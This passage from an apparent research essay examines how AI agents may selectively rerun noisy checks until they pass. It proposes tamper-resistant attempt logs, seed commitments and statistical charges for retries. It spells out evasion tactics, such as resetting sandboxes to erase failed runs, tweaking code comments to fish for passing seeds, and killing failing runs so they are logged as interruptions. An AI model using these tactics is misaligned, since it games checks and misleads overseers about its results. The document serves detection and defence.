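Luo and colleagues looked for selective reporting of metrics and did not find it. They gave both systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and added errors to the test labels that lowered one measure more than the other. Neither system consistently reported the higher score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When the shape-weighted measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the label errors made it the lower of the two.

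This finding is compatible with the evidence of selection, because much of that evidence comes from set-ups that encourage selection. BaitBench and autoresearch tell agents to keep experimenting and to retain whatever improves the score, and Miao and colleagues required each agent to produce 100 analyses. How much an agent selects may therefore depend as much on its instructions and the surrounding software as on the model.

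An experiment could measure rerolling directly by giving agents a faulty program and the noisy check from the running example, with no instructions about retries. It would compare how often an agent reruns the check on an unchanged program after a failure and after a pass. If the two rates are equal, the agent is probably just being careful. If it reruns 60% of failures but only 5% of passes, it is selecting for passes, even if it never says so.

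## Recording attempts so that discarded ones still count

Comparing how often an agent reruns a check after failures and after passes requires a record of every run, including those the agent discarded. Ordinary logs often don't provide one. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that a log of prompts, tool calls and timestamps is necessary but not sufficient, because readers also need to know which files support which claim. To detect selection, they also need to know which earlier results the agent passed over, which an attempt log records.

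### What an attempt log contains

| Field | What it holds | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An identifier that the agent does not choose | Collect all attempts at one goal |
| Parent attempt | The earlier attempt that this one repeats or continues | Tell a repeat from the next step |
| Snapshot identifier | The saved state from which the attempt started | Find resets |
| Seed | The starting number for the random number generator, if there is one | Tell a new draw from a replay |
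| Tool and version | The exact tool, with its settings for automatic retries | Notice a change of tool between attempts |
| Full command or query | The exact text, and the version of any program it ran on | Recognise repeats and near-repeats |
| Result | The output, or a note that none arrived | Count failures, errors and timeouts |
| Stated reason for retrying | The agent's own explanation | Compare the explanation with the last result |
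| Kept | Whether the agent used the result | See what the agent selected, and from what |

The software that runs the tools should write the log, since an agent that writes its own can leave things out. The software should also create an entry before each attempt begins, and add the result and the decision to keep it as later entries. If it wrote an entry only when a run finished, an agent could stop a run that was going badly and leave no trace. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of neural network design by researchers and AI agents, created each run's record before the run started waiting for a processor. Its 482 run records include 31 failed or killed runs.

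### Counting the draws

Suppose the result of the noisy check depends only on its seed, and an agent reports "the check passed". The agent's log for the task contains six attempts, all with the same command and the same versions of the check and the program.

| Attempt | Parent | Snapshot | Seed | Result | Stated reason for retrying | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | S0 | 411 | Fail | none | No |
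| 2 | 1 | S0 | 411 | Fail | "Possible glitch" | No |
| 3 | 2 | S0 | 902 | Fail | "Test may be flaky" | No |
| 4 | 3 | S0 | 377 | Timed out | "Test may be flaky" | No |
| 5 | 4 | S0 | 158 | Fail | "Last run timed out" | No |
| 6 | 5 | S0 | 640 | Pass | "Test may be flaky" | Yes |

Attempt 2 used the same snapshot and seed as attempt 1, so it had to give the same result and does not count as a new draw. The timeout counts because the time limit may have hidden a failure. That leaves five draws. If the check also depended on timing, which no seed controls, attempt 2 could have given a different result and the count would be six.

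With five draws, a faulty program gets at least one pass 22.6% of the time. But the log is worth more than the count alone, because the failures are evidence too. As before, start from even odds and let each pass or failure shift them by a factor of 19. Someone who sees only the pass, and takes it for the result of a single run, will put the odds at 19 to 1 that the program is sound. Someone who sees the log has one pass and three independent failures, which makes the odds 361 to 1 that the program is faulty. (This ignores the timeout, which is fair if sound and faulty programs time out equally often.)

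The count should include every attempt at the task, not just the chain that led to the kept result. The snapshot and parent fields also show whether the agent restarted the task each time or saved its progress between checks. Saving progress allows far more selection.

### Planned runs and missing entries

Readers can notice a missing entry only if they know what should be there. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose that researchers fix a list of expected runs before an experiment starts. If they plan 24 runs and 20 succeed, the final account must cover all 24, and retries do not lengthen the list. In Waks and Glocker's view, retries bias a result only when the account omits attempts, so that a run that needed several tries looks like one clean success.

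Eighteen AI judges received eight study packages, each with a deliberate fault. When the package contradicted itself, for example by giving unequal budgets to the methods under comparison, 16 to 18 judges flagged the fault. Only one flagged a missing results file that the study's plan required. The judges were told to abstain if they lacked information, and many did, so the low figure does not mean that they approved the package. They could not tell from the package alone that the file was required, because the same package could be complete under one plan and incomplete under another.

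Serial numbers are an easier safeguard. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a group of agents that kept a numbered ledger of the errors they caught. The numbers run to 256, and anyone can see that 79 is missing (nobody ever assigned it). Keeping two independent logs also helps. For the 288 judgments in their experiment, Waks and Glocker had 309 entries in one log and 303 in another, and had to account for the difference of six.

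Serial numbers reveal entries missing from the middle of a log but not from the end. If the last ten entries disappear, the remaining numbers still run in order. A reset removes the latest entries in this way from a log kept inside the sandbox.

### Keeping the log out of reach of a reset

If an agent counts its runs in a file inside the sandbox and restores the sandbox after each failure, each reset also returns the counter to zero. If the agent fails nineteen times and passes on the twentieth run, the file shows only one run.

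Even careful records can be lost if they are kept inside the sandbox, because restoring an earlier snapshot can roll them back. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps append-only records, meaning it can add entries but may not change existing ones. They include plans that it commits before the experiments and every call to an outside model, with its cost. But the records sit in the agent's own directory, so a snapshot that covered the directory would roll them back too. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an AI research assistant, keeps a hash-chained notebook. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which is a short code computed from its contents, so a change to an old entry breaks every later link. But restoring an earlier snapshot leaves a shorter chain in which all the links still match, and a reader can detect the loss only with a copy of the latest hash from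 somewhere else.

Security researchers call this problem a rollback attack, in which someone gives a protected program an old but genuine copy of its saved state. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a password checker that an attacker rolls back to undo a password change. An attacker could also roll back the checker to erase the record of wrong guesses and keep guessing without limit, much as an agent can keep resetting a noisy check.

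One remedy is a monotonic counter, which is kept in trusted hardware and can only go up. Each time the program saves its state, it increases the counter and stores the new value with the state. On restarting, it compares the stored value with the counter and refuses any state whose value is too low. Parno and colleagues call this technique fragile. If the computer crashes after the counter goes up but before the program saves its state, no saved state will ever match and the program can never resume. The counters were also slow. The standard for the most common security chip at the time required chips to support only one increase every five seconds, while DeltaBox could roll back a sandbox about 2,700 times in that interval.

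Memoir therefore avoids these counters. It keeps a short summary of all the requests the program has received in a small protected memory. After a crash, the program may resume from its last saved state, but only with the same request as before. The program must also be deterministic, with any random numbers drawn from a protected seed, so that repeating a request reveals nothing new. Such a summary would also let someone check that an attempt log is complete, because a log that left out any request would not match it.

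Most developers want to record resets rather than prevent them, so they need something simpler. They can keep the log on a separate machine where the sandbox software can only add entries. *Symposium* (2026) follows a similar principle for research communities by keeping their lasting history separate from the agents that work on it. Trusted hardware is useful when readers do not trust the developer, who could roll back the log as easily as an agent can roll back a sandbox. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) presents an append-only ledger built for cloud services that lets a program check whether the data it received from storage is the latest version.

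None of this helps if the true result never reaches the log. Waks and Glocker state that their method assumes a recording path that the agent cannot rewrite.

### Committing before the draw

A commitment made before a run can prevent some of the selection that a log would only reveal afterwards. The usual way to commit to a seed is to publish its hash before the run and the seed itself afterwards, so that anyone can check that they match. This alone does little to stop an agent that can test seeds in private, because the agent can find a lucky seed and then commit to it.

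The agent has to submit its finished program before the testing system chooses the seed. If the system computed the seed from the program's hash alone, the agent could predict it and keep editing a comment in the code until it found a seed that the faulty program would pass, which would take about 20 edits on average. The system should therefore compute the seed from both the hash and a secret number. Resubmitting the same program then always gives the same seed and verdict, so twenty attempts with it count as one draw and the faulty program's chance of passing stays at 5%.

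Giving each program a fixed seed removes only the randomness that the seed controls, and much of the randomness in software tests comes from timing. Each edited program also gets a new seed. If the agent submits twenty versions that differ only in their comments, its chance of a pass returns to 64.2%, and the reason can be found only in the log.

An attempt must also count from the moment it starts. Parno and colleagues considered having a program save its result in encrypted form and reveal it only after the user confirmed the request. They rejected this design partly because an attacker could learn enough from the size of the encrypted result, or the time it took, to decide whether to confirm. Declining to confirm would then have the same effect as a rollback.

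### Preregistering experiments with AI agents

Researchers can commit to a whole procedure in the same way. Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments with AI models as subjects. Researchers would fix the exact model version, the full prompt, the random seeds, the time limits and the maximum number of retries before collecting data.

Without a fixed retry policy, she warns, researchers can retry failed responses selectively, or change the rule after seeing whether retries improve the result. Refusals raise a similar problem, because a researcher can exclude them, fill in a value, ask again or treat them as a separate kind of answer. Suppose 50 of 100 responses are "yes", 30 are "no" and 20 are refusals. The share of "yes" is 62.5% if the researcher excludes the refusals and 50% if they stay in the total, and asking again could put it anywhere from 50% to 70%.

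The template lets a study change course if the researchers write the rule for doing so in advance. For the noisy check, the rule might be "run once; rerun only if no result arrives, and at most three times". Waks and Glocker likewise fix the rules for adapting an experiment rather than the exact path it will follow.

Vaccaro quotes an objection from Horton and colleagues, who find it hard to see the benefit of preregistration when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. She replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages a hidden search. To expose any search before registration, she provides a template in which researchers report how many prompts and which models they tried beforehand, and must attest that data collection has not begun. She also encourages them to archive complete logs of inputs and outputs. She accepts that dishonest researchers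 can still lie, but an attempt log kept by someone else would make such a lie much easier to catch.

Vaccaro cites studies finding that, in research on people, preregistered work reported smaller effects and more null results. This is encouraging because less selection would produce the same pattern, although researchers who preregister may also choose different things to study.

### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

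*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Torres (2026, *No. 036*) dates to November 19, 2026, describes record-keeping on a much larger scale. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories produced 936 studies. According to Maier (2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*), the agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them. Agents also audited the studies by recomputing headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

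Such a ledger guards against invented and miscopied numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) also uses saved result files to trace numbers in agent-written papers. But the ledger starts from the reported numbers, so it can omit unreported results. If an agent ran an experiment 20 times and reported only the best score, that score would link to a genuine file and pass the audit.

In one of the studies, the result matched its file but was misleading because the script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer. An agent serving as a journal editor discovered this by reading the code. A log outside the script's control would have kept the original failures. According to Maier, reviewers who read only the text were less reliable. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Times Higher Education also reports that agents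 overlooked errors in experimental code when they judged studies by the manuscript alone.

The agents also mistook faults in their setup for findings. In one case, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A result field that separates errors from genuine failures would help prevent this.

Only 22.6% of the studies in this community reported support for their main hypothesis, and negative results earned the same credit as positive ones. This is some evidence against widespread selection for positive results, but agents could still have chosen favourable runs within a study.

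### What a log can and cannot expose

A log doesn't show retries inside a vendor's tool, because it records only one command and one result per call. If the vendor's version of the noisy check silently repeats a failed run up to three times, five logged calls could contain 20 draws. A reviewer can still detect the retries by testing the tool on a program known to be faulty. Over 100 calls, a single-run check should pass about 5 times, and one with hidden retries about 18 or 19 times. The reviewer can then treat each call as one draw with an 18.5% chance of passing a faulty program, without learning how the tool works inside.

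A log that stores the full text will show reworded queries and programs that the agent resubmitted with trivial edits, but software that looks for identical entries won't count them as repeats. Someone has to judge which queries were attempts to find the same thing. A cautious reader can count every query about a claim as a separate attempt, which gives an upper limit on the number of attempts but penalises an agent for searching thoroughly.

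When several agents split the attempts, each agent's log may contain only one. In R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, Autoscience founder Eliot Cowan describes having 100 systems work independently towards the same goal and "taking the best of the results". A shared log reveals this selection if the coordinating software gives every agent the same task identifier, but it cannot include attempts made under another account or at another company.

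The agent's stated reasons are the least reliable field. Some can be checked against the log. In the sample log, "last run timed out" matches the result before it, while "possible glitch" follows an ordinary failure. But an agent can give a true reason and still be selecting results. The noisy check is flaky, but an agent that mentions this only after failures is still retrying because it disliked the result. Requiring agents to give reasons also does not seem to restrain them much, since Prasad and colleagues found no sign that written reflection reduced reward hacking in BaitBench. Readers should therefore classify each retry by the result that came before it, and use the stated reason only as a lead to check.

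## Charging for attempts

Once a reviewer knows the number of attempts from a log, they can subtract a charge for them from the result. In the running example, a pass on the noisy check counts as 4.32 bits before the charge. The charge should leave only the bits that the pass is worth given the number of retries.

### Three charging rules

The simplest rule sets a limit of n attempts in advance and charges log₂ n bits, even if the agent passes on the first attempt. With a limit of 20, the charge is 4.32 bits, which cancels the full value of a pass.

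A reviewer with records from many tasks can charge log₂ E[N] bits, where E[N] is the average number of draws, because redrawing makes any result at most E[N] times as likely as it is in a single draw. An agent that stops at its first pass averages 12.83 runs on a faulty program, so the charge is log₂ 12.83 = 3.68 bits. This leaves 0.64 bits of evidence from a pass, which matches the agent's true pass rate of 64.2% on that program, since −log₂ 0.642 = 0.64.

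An open-ended schedule needs neither a limit nor an average. It charges log₂(k(k + 1)) bits for a result from attempt k, which is 1 bit at the first attempt and 8.7 bits at the twentieth. The charges come from weights of 1/(k(k + 1)). These weights sum to 1 over all attempts, because each equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and everything after the initial 1 cancels.

| Rule | Charge (bits) | Bits left in a pass | What the reviewer has to know |
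|---|---|---|---|
| Preset cap of 20 | 4.32 | 0 | The limit, set in advance |
| Expected number of draws | 3.68 | 0.64 | The average for faulty programs |
| Open-ended, attempt 1 | 1.00 | 3.32 | The attempt number |
| Open-ended, attempt 4 | 4.32 | 0 | The attempt number |
| Open-ended, attempt 20 | 8.71 | −4.39 | The attempt number |

All three rules aim to guarantee that a faulty program has b or more bits after the charge with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ. Under the open-ended schedule, attempt k can leave b or more bits only if its result is so good that a single draw would match it with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ/(k(k + 1)). These bounds sum to 2⁻ᵇ over all attempts.

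The cap and the open-ended schedule rely only on adding probabilities, so they hold even if the attempts depend on one another. The rule based on the average holds only if each attempt is a fresh draw, independent of the earlier ones. If the faulty program passes on exactly one of 20 seeds, an agent that tries them all in random order needs 10.5 attempts on average to find it. Under the rule, its chance of a pass would be at most 52.5%, but a pass is certain.

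Charging log₂ k bits for a result from attempt k is too little for an agent that chooses when to stop, because the corresponding weights, 1/k, add up to 3.6 over 20 attempts. If the check returned a finely graded score, an agent could stop as soon as its result looked like a 1-in-20 event after the charge, and a faulty program would reach that threshold within those 20 attempts 16.6% of the time.

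A developer who wants to accept at most 5% of faulty programs needs 4.32 bits to remain after the charge. Under the cap, each attempt must then require two passes in a row, which are worth 8.64 bits. With this requirement, a faulty program succeeds within 20 attempts 4.9% of the time, and a sound program, which passes each run 95% of the time, succeeds on its first attempt 90% of the time. The open-ended schedule requires two passes in a row for the first four attempts, three from the fifth to the nineteenth, four from the twentieth to the eighty-eighth, and so on. A faulty program then succeeds about 1.2% of the time, however long the agent keeps trying.

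### Bonferroni and alpha spending

Statisticians already use two of these rules. The Bonferroni correction is the preset cap applied to p-values. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests at the 0.05 level, each p-value has to be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Multiplying every p-value by 20 has the same effect, as does subtracting log₂ 20 bits from log₂(1/p).

Alpha spending divides the error allowance α unequally among tests. Test k gets a share αγₖ, where the weights γₖ add up to at most 1. The open-ended schedule uses γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)). With α = 0.05, its threshold is 0.025 for the first test and 0.00012 for the twentieth. Clinical trials can use higher thresholds because their successive analyses share most of the data.

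Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, proves that alpha spending still works when each decision shapes the next candidate, as when an agent adopts a new model and then tries to improve on it. Given the history that led to each candidate, the proof limits the risk of wrongly adopting it to αγₖ, then sums these limits. Guo also ran a simulation in which no candidate was a real improvement, using a valid test for each candidate but not correcting for the number of candidates tested. By the 500th candidate, 99.9% of runs contained at least one false adoption.

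The strict alpha-spending rule also misses real improvements. When 5% of 500 candidates were better by the required margin, it adopted 41.5% of those. Rules that control the false discovery rate, the average share of adoptions that are false, adopted up to 89%. A developer who can tolerate a few mistakes among many adoptions may prefer such a rule.

### How e-values combine

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes it as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if there is no effect, so large winnings are evidence of an effect. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) explains that when there is no effect, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20.

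The factor of 19 in the earlier odds calculations is an e-value. If each pass scores 19 and each failure scores 1/19, a faulty program's average score is 0.05 × 19 + 0.95/19 = 1.

Vovk and Wang show that a fixed number of e-values can always be averaged, even if they depend on one another in unknown ways. One pass and 19 failures average exactly 1, which is no evidence that the program is sound. But the number of runs has to be set in advance. If the agent stops at its first pass, the average e-value for a faulty program is about 2.8.

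Multiplying e-values is valid if they are independent, or if each one averages at most 1 given everything before it. The running product remains valid no matter when the agent stops, so statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. Ordinary p-values lack this property, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains.

The agent may not report its largest e-value unadjusted, because for a faulty program the largest of 20 averages 12.2. Vovk and Wang prove that if a valid rule treats all the e-values alike and assumes nothing about how they depend on one another, its result cannot exceed both 1 and their average. Dividing the largest by 20 makes it valid again, since it then cannot exceed the average. Dividing by 20 corresponds to the preset cap, and dividing the e-value from attempt k by k(k + 1) corresponds to the open-ended schedule.

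Multiplication works well for the noisy check because failures count against the program. Suppose the agent may run the check as often as it likes but needs a product of at least 20. One net pass gives only 19, so it needs two more passes than failures, which gives 361. A faulty program has a 1/361 (0.28%) chance of ever reaching that product, while a sound one reaches it after 2.2 runs on average. Each run needs a fresh seed, because an agent that could replay a lucky one would multiply by 19 each time without gaining any evidence.

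*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that anytime-valid tests correct for repeated looks over time but not for a search across many places where an effect might appear. One running product covers all runs of the check on one program. If an agent tries 20 different faulty programs, with a new product for each, the test must also correct for the number of programs tried.

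### E-values in automated experiments

In a 2026 article, Lindon, of Netflix, describes using anytime-valid tests in canary tests, in which a company first gives new software to a small random group of devices. Engineers need to look at the data continuously so that they can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence allows. A single canary test may also monitor hundreds of related measurements, such as loading times. Procedures based on e-values can control the false discovery rate no matter how these measurements depend on one another.

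Lindon proposes the same methods for agents that edit code, run a new canary test and use the result to decide what to try next. The agent would use an anytime-valid test within each experiment and control the false discovery rate across experiments. Without the second control, the agent could base all its later experiments on a false finding. Lindon makes a good case that the methods suit the task, but reports no trial with agents.

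POPPER, the agent system described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), provides such a trial. One agent designs a sequence of tests that try to refute a hypothesis by checking its implications, and another carries them out. POPPER converts each test's p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values. To keep false positives below 10%, it accepts a hypothesis once the product reaches 10.

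In one example, POPPER tested whether a gene regulates an immune signal. The first test gave p = 1 and cut the product of e-values from 1 to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave p = 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78. These figures fit the formula e = 0.5/√p only if the unfinished third test also halved the product, so POPPER seems to penalize attempts that yield no result.

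On three collections of hypotheses with no real effect, POPPER's false-positive rates were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%. Fisher's combined test, an older way of pooling p-values, gave 31.1%, 26.4% and 17.3%. But POPPER's guarantee assumes that every test is relevant and every p-value valid, and no method of combining e-values can make up for a badly designed test. On one collection, the rate rose from 8.2% to 34% when the researchers removed the step that checks each test's relevance, and to 78% when they used a weaker language model.

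### Private selection and target charging

Differential privacy is a guarantee that limits what an output reveals about any one person. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, use the standard definition. An analysis M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

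With ε = 0.1, changing one person's data can make an output at most 1.105 times as likely.

Keeping the best of m private runs can multiply the privacy loss by m. Suppose each run passes or fails, and one person's data changes the chance of a failure by a factor of e^0.1. The best of 20 runs is a failure only if all 20 fail, so the chance of that changes by a factor of e², or about 7.39. Papernot and Steinke confirm in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) that no multiple smaller than m is safe in general when the number of runs is fixed.

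Liu and Talwar avoid this growth by letting chance decide the number of runs. After each run, the analyst stops with a fixed probability g, whatever the result, and then releases the best result so far. The probability of releasing result x is

g · q(x) / [ (g + (1 − g) · A(x)) · (g + (1 − g) · B(x)) ],

where q(x) is the chance of x in one run, A(x) the chance of a better result, and B(x) the chance of a result at least as good. One person's data can change q(x) and each of the two factors below the line by at most e^ε, so the total cost is 3ε, however many runs take place.

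If the analyst instead repeats until a run reaches a known target, the probability of x is q(x) divided by the chance of reaching the target. Only these two quantities can change, so the privacy loss is 2ε. Liu and Talwar show that this factor of two is unavoidable even in simple settings. Papernot and Steinke also achieve 2ε without a known target, by drawing the number of runs from a different distribution.

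Keeping the privacy loss this low requires many more runs. For a method that succeeds half the time, 20 plain repetitions reduce the chance of failure to about one in a million. Talwar (2024) notes in *Privacy-Computation trade-offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* that random stopping needs on the order of a million runs for the same reliability. He also proves that any method that keeps the privacy loss within a constant multiple of a single run's faces a similar trade-off.

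Target charging applies when an analyst runs many tests and expects most to be negative. *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Analysis across Interactive Computations* (Cohen and Lyu, 2023) lets the analyst name the expected outcome of each test and counts only the tests that turn out differently, here called hits. For small ε, each hit uses about as much of the privacy budget as two ordinary tests. With ε = 0.01, 1,000 tests and 30 hits, the total is roughly 0.6, compared with 10 if every test counts in full. The bound has a small chance of failing, which shrinks as the number of hits grows, so an analysis with only a few hits is still charged a substantial minimum.

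These theorems do not bound an agent's optimization, because they compare the same procedure on two data sets, while measuring selection requires comparing many draws with one. If no personal data affects the noisy check, ε is zero, and keeping the best of a million runs loses no privacy even though a pass is almost certain. Random stopping with g = 1/20 reduces the privacy multiple from 20 to 3, but the faulty program still passes 51.3% of the time. Target charging would count 19 failures followed by a pass as one hit.

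A developer could decide at random when an agent must stop, so that the agent never gets another attempt because a result was disappointing. A developer could also charge an agent only when it uses a result, provided that the charge covers the discarded attempts.

### Ways to avoid the charge

An agent can make any number of attempts without a charge if its final claim rests on one fresh confirmation run, fixed in advance, whose result it must keep. A faulty program passes that run 5% of the time, even after a thousand earlier attempts. If the agent has up to 20 attempts to reach the confirmation run, a faulty program passes both stages 3.2% of the time. If the agent can start again whenever the confirmation fails, the chance of passing both rises to 47.9% over 20 cycles, so the confirmation runs then need a charge too. A single confirmation run also rejects 5% of sound programs. Requiring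 two passes in three fresh runs lowers both error rates to 0.7%.

Guo tested how much the fresh data matters, using candidates that fell just short of real improvements. When the system chose a candidate before seeing the data used to judge it, it wrongly accepted 0.052% of candidates. When it used the same data to pick the best of 64 variants and to decide whether to accept it, the rate rose to 3.802%. When it picked the same way but collected new data for the decision, the rate was only 0.063%, so nearly all of the increase came from reusing the data.

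A confirmation run gives a fair estimate for the chosen candidate, but it can't recover a better one that the agent wrongly passed over. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models 60 noisy measurements each to find a good protein in a simulation. One model often trusted single readings. Replacing its last round with repeat tests of its leading candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by picking the wrong one. In the main setting, three others made the opposite mistake and used 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats, leaving too few for new candidates.

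Reporting the average of all runs also avoids the penalty for extra attempts, but again only if the agent sets the number of runs in advance. If the agent instead stops at the first pass, or after 20 runs without one, the pass rate it reports for a faulty program averages 14.7%, nearly three times the true rate.

A hard budget of attempts limits selection directly. *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) asked agents to invent ways of marking AI-generated text that a detector can recognise. The first agent in each series could submit four designs to a private grader and each later agent only one, which led to more creative designs and less fine-tuning of settings. The series still produced 52 graded designs in total, so the limit on each agent did not limit selection across agents. *AutoMark* sensibly tested its two chosen designs on separate data.

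Reliability engineers use retry budgets to stop repeated requests from overloading services that are already failing. Slides from a USENIX conference suggest allowing retries to make up at most 10% of outgoing requests. AWS's *Retry behavior*, a guide to Amazon's cloud software, describes an allowance that shrinks with each retry and grows again when requests succeed. Both rules protect servers well but would be weak protection against selection. Out of 1,000 requests, an agent could use all 100 permitted retries on one faulty program and get a pass 99.4% of the time. It could also restore an allowance like Amazon's by running trivial checks that always succeed. Budgets for agents therefore need a separate limit for each claim, and a pass must not restore used retries.

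### Useful search and free retries

The main objection to charging for attempts is that it may discourage useful work. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured how a hard limit affects coding agents. On 136 repair tasks, a limit equal to about two typical attempts reduced the share solved from 73.5% to 53.5%, but it also reduced the tokens used per solved task roughly twelvefold. Telling the agents about the limit did not help. The limit probably prevented mostly honest repair attempts, since the agents were fixing programs and not rerunning a noisy check.

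However, a larger budget does not always improve the agent's method. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), where agents run experiments to find out what causes what, a budget 125 times larger raised the share of exactly correct answers from 17% to 78%. But the agent ran controlled experiments only with the largest budget, and then in only 15% of cases. Limiting how much the agent could buy at once made it test properly.

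A statistical charge is gentler than a hard limit because it lets the agent continue and only requires stronger evidence at the end, which good work can usually supply. Under the e-value rule, a sound program needs 2.2 runs on average instead of one. A result that a reliable check can confirm, such as a formal proof, needs no charge for correctness.

Some other retries could go uncharged. AWS retries only errors that are plausibly temporary, such as a dropped connection, which don't depend on whether the request was wrong. An exact replay of an earlier draw can go uncharged as long as the agent doesn't count it as new evidence. A retry after a missing result should go uncharged only if passing and failing runs are equally likely to go missing, as when a connection fails before the check starts. A timeout, which AWS treats as retryable, may not meet this condition.

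An agent could abuse the exemption to hide unwelcome results. Suppose it recognises 99% of failing runs from their early output and kills them, and the software records them as interruptions. If the agent keeps the first run that finishes, a faulty program passes 84% of the time without any charge. The agent could also set a short time limit that mainly cuts off failing runs, or overload its own sandbox when a test is going badly.

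The software that runs the tools should decide which retries don't count as attempts, using error codes that it records before any output reaches the agent. Runs that the agent stops itself should count. Exempt retries still need a limit. A reviewer can test the exemption by comparing how often runs go missing for programs known to be sound and for programs known to be faulty.
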